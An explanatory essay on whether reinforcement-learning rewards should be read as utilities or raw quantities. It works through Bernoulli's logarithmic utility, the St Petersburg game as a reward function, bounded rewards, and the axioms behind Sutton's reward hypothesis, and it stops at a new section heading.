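# Are rewards in reinforcement learning utilities or raw quantities, and what attitudes to risk follow?

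## What reward, utility and attitude to risk mean

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a number called reward. The reward may stand for points in a video game or a person's rating of an answer. Chance usually affects how much reward the program gets, so the standard methods aim for the highest reward on average. Whether the average is the right target depends on what the number measures. A coin toss between 100 points and nothing averages 50 points, but many people offered the same toss in money would rather have 50 for sure. Since Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, the usual explanation has distinguished an amount of money from its utility, which is roughly how much the money is worth to the person who gets it. A reward can likewise be an amount or a utility, and the two call for different attitudes to the same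 gamble.

### The learning problem

The learner is called the agent. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a robot's position and battery charge, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, an office robot that collects empty cans might get a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Its policy determines, among other things, how often it keeps searching when the battery is low.

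One run produces a whole sequence of rewards, and the return is their sum. Most work also uses a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use the common definition, in which the return of a run is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a can on each of three steps gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

The same policy can earn different returns on different runs. The standard goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, weighted by their probabilities. Training a policy to maximise expected return does not imply that the trained agent wants reward. Because only the average counts, a policy that always earns 50 is as good as one that earns 100 or 0 with equal probability. The standard goal is therefore risk-neutral in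 the return, meaning that spread makes no difference if the expected return stays the same. An agent that dislikes such spread is risk-averse in the return, and one that likes it is risk-seeking. These terms need to be tied to a particular quantity, since an agent can be risk-neutral in one quantity and risk-averse in another.

### Why a gamble can be worth less than its mean

A utility function u assigns a number to every outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability that the act leads to that outcome. If utility rises in a straight line with money, expected utility ranks gambles as expected money does. If utility is concave, so that each extra coin adds less than the one before, the ranking changes.

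*Daniel Bernoulli's Utility* gives the example of someone with 100 ducats who considers a fair coin toss for 50 of them, and whose utility is the natural logarithm of wealth. They would end with 50 or 150 ducats, which have utilities of 3.912 and 5.011, an average of 4.461. Keeping the 100 ducats gives 4.605. The toss is fair in money but lowers expected utility, because losing 50 ducats takes away 0.693 and winning 50 adds only 0.405. A utility of 4.461 corresponds to 86.60 ducats, which is the certainty equivalent of the toss, the sure amount this person values exactly as much as the gamble. It is 13.40 ducats below the mean outcome of 100. That difference is the risk premium, which HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines as the most income an agent would give up to be free of the risk.

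A measure of how strong the aversion is at a given wealth comes from Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, who studied utility functions for money and related his measure to the risk premium. Economists call it the Arrow-Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion:

A(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w)

The numerator measures how fast the value of a further unit falls, and dividing by u′ cancels the arbitrary unit of utility. The textbook chapter *Risk Aversion* shows that for small risks the premium is about half the coefficient times the variance. Logarithmic utility has A(w) = 1/w, so this rule gives a premium of ½ × 1/100 × 2500 = 12.5 for the coin toss above. That is fairly close to the exact premium of 13.40, given that half the person's wealth is at stake.

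For an agent with logarithmic utility, the coefficient of absolute risk aversion is 1/w, which falls as wealth w grows, so a rich agent is close to risk-neutral about small sums. With CARA (constant absolute risk aversion) utility, u(w) = 1 − exp(−aw), the coefficient is a at every level of wealth, so choices between gambles do not depend on wealth.

### Two senses of utility

For Bernoulli, the logarithm measured the good that money does its owner. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lottery ticket gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, and a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it but a pauper cannot. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick later identified utility with pleasure or happiness. On any such view, there would be a fact about how good an outcome is even in a world without gambles. Whether a person should accept every gamble with a high enough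 average goodness is then a separate question. Someone who declines some of these gambles is risk-averse about goodness itself, and can be so without incoherence.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started with preferences between gambles. If those preferences are consistent in a few specified ways, one can number the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. The number given to each outcome is its von Neumann-Morgenstern utility for that agent, and it describes only the agent's preferences. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* calls it a "decision utility" and considers someone who will not give up 100 dollars for a 10 per cent chance of 1,000, although the expected money is the same. The refusal shows that this person's u(100) is greater than 0.1 × u(1,000) + 0.9 × u(0). They may need the money or just hate gambling, and the utilities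 already reflect either reason.

An agent therefore cannot be risk-averse in von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. If it turns down a gamble with an expected utility of 50 for a certain outcome with a utility of 40, either the assigned utilities are wrong or no correct ones exist. None exist if the agent cares about the spread of outcomes in a way that no assignment of utilities can reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences.

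How the two senses relate is still a live dispute among economists. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What’s in a u?*, set Bernoulli's view against the one they associate with Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, for whom the utility function represents attitude to risk "and nothing more". They then try to separate the two inside expected utility theory. Suppose there were a second good that served as a yardstick, so that trading it against money revealed the worth f(m) of each sum m when nothing is uncertain. Suppose too that the amount of the yardstick a person held never affected their choices between money gambles. Alaoui and Penta prove that the person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility must then have the form

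u(m) = g(f(m))

where g is either a straight line or a CARA function, possibly one that bends towards liking risk. The curve f carries the falling value of money, and g carries the person's attitude to risk as such. The Arrow-Pratt coefficient of u splits accordingly into α·f′(m), where α is the constant coefficient of g, plus the coefficient of f. Two people who value money identically can thus accept different gambles. The yardstick is an idealisation, and one may doubt that any real good behaves like it, though Alaoui and Penta do discuss proxies. What the construction does establish is that risk aversion in Bernoulli's utility fits within expected utility theory. The von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is then g(f(m)), and about that the person is neutral.

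### Shifting, stretching and bending

Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities have no fixed zero or unit. Multiplying every utility by a positive number b and adding a constant c changes the expected utility of each gamble from E[u] to b·E[u] + c. This leaves the order of the gambles the same, much as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two average temperatures is higher.

Changing the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities can change choices, even if the outcomes keep their order. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a walker faces a 60 per cent chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If 0, 5 and 10 are replaced with 2, 4 and 8, taking the umbrella is worth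 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The gap between carrying the umbrella and walking dry with free hands was equal to the gap between getting wet and carrying the umbrella, but is now twice as large. A walker who maximises the expected value of the new numbers is therefore risk-seeking with respect to the old ones.

In reinforcement learning, a constant can be added freely to the return as a whole, but not always to each reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which behaviour is best. Adding a constant to every reward is also harmless if all runs have the same length, but if the agent's actions affect how long a run lasts, longer runs collect the constant more often. For example, an agent that receives −1 for every step in a maze earns most by leaving quickly. Adding 2 to each reward gives it +1 per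 step, so without discounting it earns most by never leaving.

### Two readings of reward

If rewards are utilities, the designer has chosen them so that expected return ranks gambles exactly as the designer wants. Any caution the designer wants is already built into the rewards, so maximising expected return is right by definition. If rewards are raw quantities, they count units of something, and how to weigh gambles over those units is still an open question.

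A single reward function can mix raw quantities with judgements of value. The can-collecting robot's reward of 1 per can is a plain count, but the −3 for a rescue reflects somebody's judgement that a rescue is as bad as three cans are good. Under the standard goal of maximising expected return, that judgement also determines how much risk the robot takes. Ignoring what happens afterwards, going for a can beats doing nothing as long as the chance of a rescue is below one in four, and the designer may never have considered whether that is acceptable.

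Skalse and Abate point out that one might prefer a policy that reliably earns a reward of 5 to one with an even chance of earning 11 or nothing, although the second has a higher expected reward of 5.5. This preference is sensible if reward is a quantity, but nobody could have it if 5 and 11 were von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Skalse and Abate describe such cases with two functions, both of which they call utilities. U₁ may be an amount of money, and U₂ = f(U₁), with f concave, is meant to measure the benefit of having it. An even chance of 2,000,000 dollars has a higher expected U₁ than a certain 900,000 dollars, but most people would take the 900,000. Here U₁ is a quantity, although it is called a utility, and U₂ is the function whose expectation is supposed to match people's choices.

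The training algorithm works the same way whether rewards are utilities or raw quantities. A common type keeps an estimate of the reward from each action and, after every try, moves the estimate a small fraction of the way towards the reward it received. Suppose an action gives 100 or 0 with equal probability, and the current estimate is 30. A reward of 100 raises the estimate by a fraction of 70, and a reward of 0 lowers it by the same fraction of 30, so over many tries the estimate rises until it hovers around 50, where the two changes balance. The algorithm does not use the meaning of "100" at any step. One designer may have written it for a hundred coins. Another may have chosen it carefully as a utility, so that an even chance of an outcome scored 100 or one scored 0 is worth exactly as much as a sure outcome scored 50. Both designers get the same policy, but only the first has to consider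 whether it is the policy they wanted.

### Forty for sure or an even chance of a hundred

Suppose an agent must choose between 40 for sure and a gamble with an even chance of 100 or nothing. A risk-neutral agent takes the gamble because its expected value is 50, and would prefer it to any sure amount below 50. If the numbers are utilities, comparing their expected values is enough to decide.

If they are amounts of money, the answer depends on the utility of money and perhaps on how much the agent already has. With logarithmic utility and wealth w, the sure 40 is better when

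ln(w + 40) > ½ ln(w + 100) + ½ ln w

Doubling both sides and removing the logarithms gives

(w + 40)² > w(w + 100)

w² + 80w + 1600 > w² + 100w

1600 > 20w

w < 80

At a wealth of exactly 80, the logarithmic agent is indifferent: the sure option leaves it with 120, and the gamble's certainty equivalent in final wealth is also √(180 × 80) = 120. At a wealth of 20, the gamble is worth a sure gain of about 29, so the agent takes the sure 40 instead. At a wealth of 1,000, the gamble is worth 48.8, so the agent gambles, as the risk-neutral agent does.

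An ordinary learning algorithm will reproduce the cautious choice if the designer changes the rewards. For a wealth of 20 and a task of a single step, let the reward be the logarithm of final wealth. The sure option then gives a reward of 4.09, and the gamble gives 4.79 or 3.00, an average of 3.89. The algorithm still compares average rewards, so it now chooses the sure 40. The designer must decide what counts as wealth, which is not obvious for a game score. If the score starts at zero, any gamble that might leave it there is ruled out, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

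CARA utility avoids that difficulty. A CARA agent takes the sure 40 whenever its coefficient a is above roughly 0.0082, whatever its wealth. But this threshold depends on the unit of reward. Dividing the prizes by 100, to 0.4 and 1, raises the threshold to roughly 0.82, though it changes nothing for a risk-neutral agent. If a designer rescales the rewards this way and leaves a at 0.01, an agent that used to take the sure amount will now gamble.

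## The St Petersburg game written as a reward function

An agent that maximises expected return has to accept any gamble whose mean is high enough, however small its chance of a gain. In the St Petersburg game every prize is finite but the mean is infinite, so the agent should give up any sure sum for a ticket that will probably pay a coin or two. Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility makes the mean finite and the agent cautious. Several standard assumptions of reinforcement learning also make the mean finite, but most of them don't change the agent's attitude to risk.

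### From a dice problem to a theory of risk

Nicolas Bernoulli, a mathematician in Basel and Daniel's cousin, set the problem in September 1713 in a letter to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, who had written a book on games of chance. B rolls a die until a six comes up. A pays 1 coin if that happens on the first roll, 2 on the second, 4 on the third and so on. Montmort replied that the problem had no difficulty. Richard Pulskamp's translation of the letters, *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), includes the short calculation with which Nicolas answered him. Let x be the worth of the game to B. One roll in six pays a coin, and after any other roll B faces the same game with every prize doubled, which is worth 2x. So

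x = (1 + 5 · 2x) / 6

which gives x = −1/4, an absurd value for a game in which B cannot lose. Nicolas concluded that B's expectation was infinite, and he was right, since each further roll adds more to the sum than the one before.

In 1728 Gabriel Cramer of Geneva simplified the game by using a coin. Daniel Bernoulli kept that version in his paper of 1738, which Louise Sommer translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul 1 ducat if heads comes on the first toss, and the prize doubles with each further toss. Heads comes first on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and then pays 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats, so Paul's expectation is

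½ · 1 + ¼ · 2 + ⅛ · 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

This sum grows beyond any limit. Yet Nicolas had remarked that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for 20 ducats.

The correspondents disagreed about why people refuse to pay 20 coins to play. Cramer thought that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it, so the enormous prizes for late heads are worth much less to them than their size suggests. Nicolas replied that people treat a very small chance of winning as no chance, so they do not think about the millions at all. If chances of 1/32 or less count for nothing, the game is worth 2 coins. He admitted that he could not say where the cut-off should lie, because there is little reason to ignore a chance of 1/100 if a chance of 1/99 still counts. Daniel first suggested considering how much the other player could actually pay, but Nicolas did not accept that explanation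 either.

The draft that Daniel Bernoulli sent his cousin in 1731 presented a general theory of risk, with the coin game as one example. In another example, a Petersburg merchant called Caius has goods worth 10,000 rubles coming by sea from Amsterdam. Five ships in a hundred sink on that route, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The expected loss is 500 rubles, so a merchant who maximises expected rubles never insures at that price. Bernoulli calculated that Caius should insure if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and take the risk otherwise. He objected to maximising expected money because a poor man and a rich man would then make the same choice, and the infinite price of the coin game is an extreme result of ignoring wealth in this way.

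### The logarithm and the square root

Bernoulli derived his utility function from one assumption, that a very small gain is worth less in proportion to the wealth already held. If wealth is x and the gain is dx, the gain in utility is

dy = b dx / x

where b is a constant. Adding up these small steps from a starting wealth a to a final wealth x gives

y = b ln(x / a)

He knew of exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs exactly 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom. He also counted earning power as wealth, so a beggar who would not give up begging for less than 100 ducats has a wealth of 100 ducats, and only someone who is starving has none.

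The certainty equivalent D of the ticket, for a player who already has a ducats, follows from

ln(a + D) = ½ ln(a + 1) + ¼ ln(a + 2) + ⅛ ln(a + 4) + …

For a player with no other wealth, the right-hand side is ln 2 times the series ¼ + 2/8 + 3/16 + …, which sums to 1, so the ticket is worth exactly 2 ducats. Bernoulli valued it at about 3 ducats for someone who owns 10, 4 for someone who owns 100 and 6 for someone who owns 1,000. By the same formula, a player would need to own nearly 300 billion ducats for the ticket to be worth 20.

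Cramer had tried a square root, which he applied to the prize alone without regard to the player's wealth. The expected utility is then

½ · √1 + ¼ · √2 + ⅛ · √4 + … ≈ 1.707

and squaring this gives a certainty equivalent of about 2.9 ducats.

A utility function can make the expectation finite without making the player cautious. *Generalized St. Petersburg games revisited* (Gut and Martin-Löf, 2015) gives a formula which implies that the prize raised to any power below 1 has a finite mean. If utility is the prize to the power 0.99, which is almost a straight line, the ticket is worth about 76 ducats to the player. A player who paid 75 would lose money on 127 plays out of 128.

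Nicolas was not satisfied with the logarithm. In 1732 he wrote to Daniel that the theory was ingenious but did not solve the problem, because he wanted to know how much one player justly owes another for the advantage he gets from the game. Nicolas valued a loan of a thousand coins to a dealer with a 1/10 chance of bankruptcy at 900, whether or not the lender could bear the loss. He wanted a fair price for a quantity of money, whereas Daniel had worked out how much a particular person should want the gamble. Daniel reports that Nicolas did not object to using the theory for that purpose.

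### Ducats as reward

The game becomes a reinforcement-learning task if the agent chooses between c ducats for sure and a ticket to play. If it takes the ticket, the stake starts at 1 ducat. On each coin toss, tails doubles the stake and gives a reward of 0, while heads gives a reward equal to the stake and ends the run. Without discounting, the return is the payout in ducats.

Let v be the expected return when the stake is 1. Half the time the agent gets 1 ducat, and otherwise it continues with a stake twice as large, which must be worth 2v:

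v = ½ · 1 + ½ · 2v = ½ + v

No finite number satisfies this equation. A Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms are based on such equations, and Nicolas's calculation of 1714 already had this form.

Reinforcement-learning texts usually associate infinite returns with tasks that never end. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) gives the example of an agent that receives +1 at every step forever, and explains that discounting or a terminal state keeps the total finite in the cases it treats. The St Petersburg game has a terminal state and lasts two tosses on average. Every completed run has a finite return, but the expected return is infinite.

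Infinite expected values can also prevent an agent from choosing the better of two games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game, which pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands. The Petrograd game is clearly better, but its expected value is also infinite, so an agent that maximises expected return ranks the two equally.

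**Discounting.** If the agent multiplies later rewards by γ for each further toss, the equation becomes v = ½ + γv, so

v = ½ / (1 − γ)

which is 50 for γ = 0.99. Gut and Martin-Löf, who interpret γ as interest on borrowed capital, also discount the first toss and so get 49.5. The price depends heavily on γ: it is 5 at 0.9 and 500 at 0.999. With γ = 0.99 the agent turns down 49 sure ducats for a ticket that pays more than 49 only once in 64 plays.

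The discount factor expresses impatience, and the agent remains risk-neutral in the discounted return, so it would leave Caius's cargo uninsured whatever his wealth. Discounting also doesn't make the expected return finite if the prize arrives at once. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody tossed the coin yesterday and recorded the result on video, so an agent that buys the ticket has no delay to discount. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that discounting also fails if the prizes grow quickly enough. If tails multiplies the stake by 2.03 instead of 2, the expected return is infinite again at γ = 0.99.

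Suppose Peter, who acts as the bank, can pay at most 2²⁰ ducats, a little over a million. The first 20 tosses each add half a ducat to the ticket's expected value. Longer games have a total probability of 1/2²⁰ and pay 2²⁰ ducats, so they add one more ducat, and the ticket is worth 11. Doubling the bank's funds adds only half a ducat. This is a good reason not to pay a fortune for any ticket that a real bank could sell. But the agent still values each ducat equally below the limit, so it prefers a 50% chance of 100 ducats to a certain 40 and never buys insurance.

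Cramer stated a similar limit in two ways. He supposed either that sums above 2²⁴ ducats would please him no more than 2²⁴, or that he could never win more than that. The game is worth 13 ducats either way. Only the limit on pleasure describes a preference, and it would still apply if the bank could pay more.

An agent that does not know the rules can estimate the game's value by playing n times and averaging its winnings. William Feller proved that, for prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, the total winnings divided by n log₂ n approach 1 in probability (quoted in Kern and Wedrich, 2013, *The dimension of the St. Petersburg game*). Bernoulli's prizes are half as large, so the average per play typically grows like ½ log₂ n, reaching about 5 ducats after a thousand plays and 10 after a million. This is roughly because n plays are enough to see games of up to log₂ n tosses, and each of those lengths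 contributes half a ducat.

Feller's law gives an entrance fee that grows with the number of plays and is fair in a weak sense, but Kern and Wedrich note that the law does not establish whether a player who pays this fee is likely to end up ahead. Later work by Anders Martin-Löf showed that the agent's estimate, the average over its plays, keeps a random error that does not shrink with more plays. A single lucky game can dominate the average. About one agent in nine will win 8,192 ducats or more at least once in its first thousand plays, and one such win adds over 8 ducats to its average.

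The average would typically take about a trillion plays to reach 20 ducats. Until then the agent would usually refuse to pay 20, like Nicolas's reasonable man. Its behaviour also fits Nicolas's explanation better than Daniel's, since prizes with a probability far below 1/n have probably never come up in n plays, so they don't affect the estimate. But the agent refuses because it lacks experience, not because of how it values money, and with more training it would pay more. The same agent would soon learn to take the 40-or-100 gamble.

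Bernoulli's solution works here if the reward is the logarithm of final wealth. The sample averages then converge without a discount or a cap, and the most the agent will pay for the ticket rises with its wealth.

### Prizes that grow faster

Logarithmic utility gives this game a finite expected utility because each doubling of the prize adds the same amount of utility. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that the expected utility is infinite if the prizes grow fast enough. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example in which utility is the base-10 logarithm of the prize. Prizes of 10², 10⁴, 10⁸, 10¹⁶ dollars and so on then have utilities of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Each possible length of game adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Prizes of 4ⁿ also give an infinite expected utility under Cramer's square root.

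The argument applies to every utility function without an upper limit, because for each n some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ. If the game pays that prize when heads first comes on toss n, each term of the sum is at least 1. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) adds that a player with logarithmic utility should prefer even a tiny fraction of such a lottery to any constant payoff, however large.

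The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's modern version of the game states the prizes directly in units of utility. Bernoulli's answer is then unavailable, because the units already account for any decline in the value of extra money. A designer can therefore take the logarithm of a reward of 2ⁿ⁻¹ only if it counts ducats. If the reward is already a utility, the agent should give up anything for the ticket, and a designer who finds that absurd has to conclude that the numbers were not the right utilities.

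A series of papers disputes Menger's conclusion and defends logarithmic utility by appeal to the growth rate of wealth that a player stakes repeatedly. According to *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), Menger's game paid a player of wealth w a prize of w · exp(2ⁿ) − w. A player with logarithmic utility would buy this ticket only at prices below their wealth, since a higher price could bring ruin. Buying at those prices is sensible because even the smallest prize is about 6.4 times the player's wealth. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) therefore calls his main finding incorrect, and *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) rejects the demand for bounded utility functions as "methodologically inapt".

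They are right about Menger's example, but the example is easy to change. Let the game pay 1 ducat if heads comes within 20 tosses, and exp(2ⁿ) ducats if it first comes on a later toss n. The expected logarithm is still infinite, so logarithmic utility limits what a player can pay only to what the player owns. A player with 1,000 ducats would hand over all of them for a ticket that pays 1 ducat in all but about one play in a million.

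### Three ways to refuse the ticket

**Bounded utility.** Kenneth Arrow argued that a rational agent's utility function must have an upper limit, because otherwise the paradox returns. The usual axioms support this view if the agent must rank gambles with infinitely many outcomes. One of them, continuity, requires that if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be 1 ducat, B be 2 ducats and C be a ticket of infinite value. Any chance of the ticket, however small, is better than 2 ducats, and with no chance of it the agent gets only 1 ducat, so no mixture is exactly as good as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that someone who really faces such a ticket may have reason to reject continuity.

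CARA utility never exceeds 1, so no choice of prizes can make the expected utility infinite, which answers Menger's objection. With a coefficient of 0.01 per ducat, Bernoulli's ticket is worth about 4 ducats. But an agent with this utility prefers 70 ducats for sure to an even chance of any fortune, however large. Caius's decision about insurance would also be the same at every level of wealth, so CARA utility doesn't address Bernoulli's original complaint that valuing a gamble by its expected payout ignores the person's wealth.

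**Ignoring tiny probabilities.** The naturalist Buffon took up Nicolas's idea in 1777 and proposed ignoring probabilities below 1/10,000. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 disregards the chance of dying within a day, which was about 1/10,000 according to mortality tables. With this threshold, Bernoulli's game is worth 6.5 ducats. But a fixed threshold can rule out every possible outcome. Each order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, yet one of those orders must come up.

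Nicholas Smith (2014) lets the threshold vary between decisions because, he argues, no rule can require infinite precision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this only permits an agent to ignore small chances, so an agent that counts them could still pay a fortune for the ticket without breaking Smith's rule. Lara Buchak's theory gives small probabilities less weight, for example by squaring them, but the ticket's value becomes infinite again if the prizes grow fast enough, so she also needs a cut-off.

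Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is a liar, because no bank has unlimited funds. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson reply that the offer still has infinite expected value if the agent gives it any chance of being genuine, since any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. Jeffrey's objection is even weaker for rewards, because a program can issue them without owning anything. Computers do limit the size of a reward, though nobody chose that limit to reflect an attitude to risk. Numbers in the usual 64-bit format stop just below 2¹⁰²⁴, which would make the ticket worth a little over 500.

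### What a bound on rewards means

Much of reinforcement-learning theory assumes that all rewards lie between −R and R for some number R. With a discount factor γ below 1, every return then lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), so no version of Menger's game can arise. This assumption resembles the bounded utility that Arrow recommended.

Theorists seem to use the assumption as a mathematical convenience, since their proofs require R to be finite but don't depend on its size. Bounds of 2²⁰ and 2⁴⁰ ducats both guarantee finite values, but if the game caps prizes at the bound, the ticket is worth 11 ducats under the first and 21 under the second. If the bound expressed a preference, someone would have to say which price was right.

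Theorists also drop the assumption of bounded rewards when an application requires it. *On solutions of the distributional Bellman equation* (2022), which studies the full distribution of the return and not only its mean, names insurance and finance as fields where unbounded rewards with frequent extreme values matter. It gives a theoretical justification for using such rewards in discounted tasks, but warns that the return may not exist if their tails are extremely heavy. An agent that plays a complete St Petersburg game at every step, with γ = 0.99 per step, has a finite return on almost every run, even though its expected return is infinite. If the game uses Menger's prizes instead, the discounted sum diverges.

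A designer can choose a bound to express a preference, as Cramer did when he said that riches beyond 2²⁴ ducats would please him no more than 2²⁴ ducats would. The designer then has to defend both the level of the bound and the shape of the curve below it, because an agent that values every ducat equally up to a million is as risk-neutral about ordinary sums as an agent with no bound. A bound added only to keep training stable, such as the score clipping used for some Atari agents, also changes which gambles the agent accepts if the original rewards ever exceed it.

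## Sutton's reward hypothesis and the axioms that make reward a utility

A designer can make an agent cautious about money by making its reward a curved function of wealth, such as Bernoulli's logarithm. This is easy for a single coin toss, but it is less obvious that a suitable reward exists for every goal an agent might pursue over thousands of steps. In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

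*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) combines Sutton's hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

Sutton's wording leaves open what the reward measures. If it has to be coins, then people who prefer 40 coins for sure to an even chance of 100 refute the hypothesis, because maximising expected coins doesn't match their goal. They may not refute it if the reward can be any number whose expected total ranks the options as they do. Bowling and colleagues read the hypothesis as a claim that such numbers exist, and work out exactly which preferences they can represent.

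### Four axioms for ranking gambles

They treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories. A history is a finite sequence of the agent's observations and actions, and a lottery assigns probabilities to finitely many histories. This excludes the St Petersburg gamble, which has infinitely many possible outcomes. The ranking covers every lottery, including those the agent's environment never offers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies if the ranking satisfies four axioms.

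Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the person who holds the goal either prefers one or is indifferent between them, as someone might be between an apple and a banana. Someone who can't compare the options at all, for example when justice conflicts with mercy, violates the axiom.

Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea violates it.

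Independence requires that if A is at least as good as B, then a coin flip that yields A on heads and C on tails is at least as good as one with the same odds that yields B on heads and C on tails. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the axiom by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, A is at least as good.

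Continuity, which came up with the St Petersburg game, requires a break-even probability for any outcome that lies between two others.

The theorem is that a ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on histories whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same way. The function is unique apart from its zero and its unit. We can find it by asking a designer for break-even points. Suppose the designer is indifferent between 40 coins for sure and a 70 per cent chance of 100. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, then u(40) = 0.7. An even chance of 100 coins has an expected utility of 0.5, so this designer prefers the sure 40. A designer whose break-even point is 40 per cent has u(40) = 0.4 and takes the gamble. Both satisfy the axioms, which put no limit on how much anyone dislikes risk in coins.

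### From whole histories to single steps

The function u assigns one number to an entire history, whereas a learning agent needs a reward after each step. Bowling and colleagues get one by subtraction. If the history so far is h and the next step is t, let the reward be

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h·t is the history h followed by t. When these differences are added up over a run, everything cancels except the utility of the full history minus that of the empty one. So the four axioms are already enough for the reward hypothesis, and rather trivially.

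But this reward can depend on everything that happened before. Suppose an office robot fetches drinks, and its designer values black coffee at 6, coffee with milk at 10, and milk alone at 0. Fetching milk then earns 4 if the robot has already brought coffee and 0 if it has not. In a longer task, the relevant event may have happened thousands of steps earlier. In general, computing the reward requires a complete memory, and Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute it. Most algorithms instead assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

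### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues add an axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to guarantee a Markov reward. It relies on the fact that choices between lotteries reveal how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. For example, A is better than B by as much as C is better than D exactly when an even chance of A or D is as good as an even chance of B or C.

Without discounting, the axiom is

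½(t·h₁) + ½h₂ ~ ½(t·h₂) + ½h₁

where ~ means "is exactly as good as" and t·h is the step t followed by the history h. Suppose a coin toss will decide between a good afternoon and a poor one, and a tedious lift ride has to come before one of them. The axiom requires indifference about which afternoon the ride delays. If the ride is worth −1 and the afternoons 10 and 2, the average is 5.5 either way.

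An impatient person would rather delay the poor afternoon. To allow for this, the general axiom gives each step its own discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 and changes the weights:

1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·h₁) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · h₂ ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·h₂) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · h₁

In terms of utility, putting t in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by γ(t).

The proof that this yields a Markov reward is short. The first four axioms supply a utility u, and since its zero is arbitrary, one can set u(ε) = 0 for the empty history ε. Define r(t) = u(t), the utility of a history that consists of the single step t. Now apply the fifth axiom with h₁ = h and h₂ = ε. The expected utilities of the two sides must be equal, and multiplying both by 1 + γ(t) gives

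u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The term with u(ε) is zero, so

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Applying this repeatedly to a three-step history gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). If γ is the same for every step, this is the ordinary discounted return. Conversely, any utility of this form satisfies u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) = r(t) for every h, and equating the left side for two histories and rearranging gives back the axiom.

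The theorem's rewards are unique up to a positive multiple, but adding a constant to them isn't allowed, because the empty history has to stay at zero. This fits the earlier maze example, where the agent learned never to leave when 2 was added to every reward.

The drinks robot's goal violates the fifth axiom. Milk alone is exactly as good as nothing, but after coffee it is better than nothing by 4, and no discount turns a gap of 0 into a gap of 4. David Abel and others had found similar failures in 2021, including the goal of acting differently in two situations, no matter which action goes with which. Bowling and colleagues show that this goal violates the same axiom. The usual repair is to include more in each observation, such as what is on the tray. Then "fetch milk with coffee on the tray" is a different step from "fetch milk with an empty tray", and each can have its own fixed reward.

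### Discounts that vary with the step

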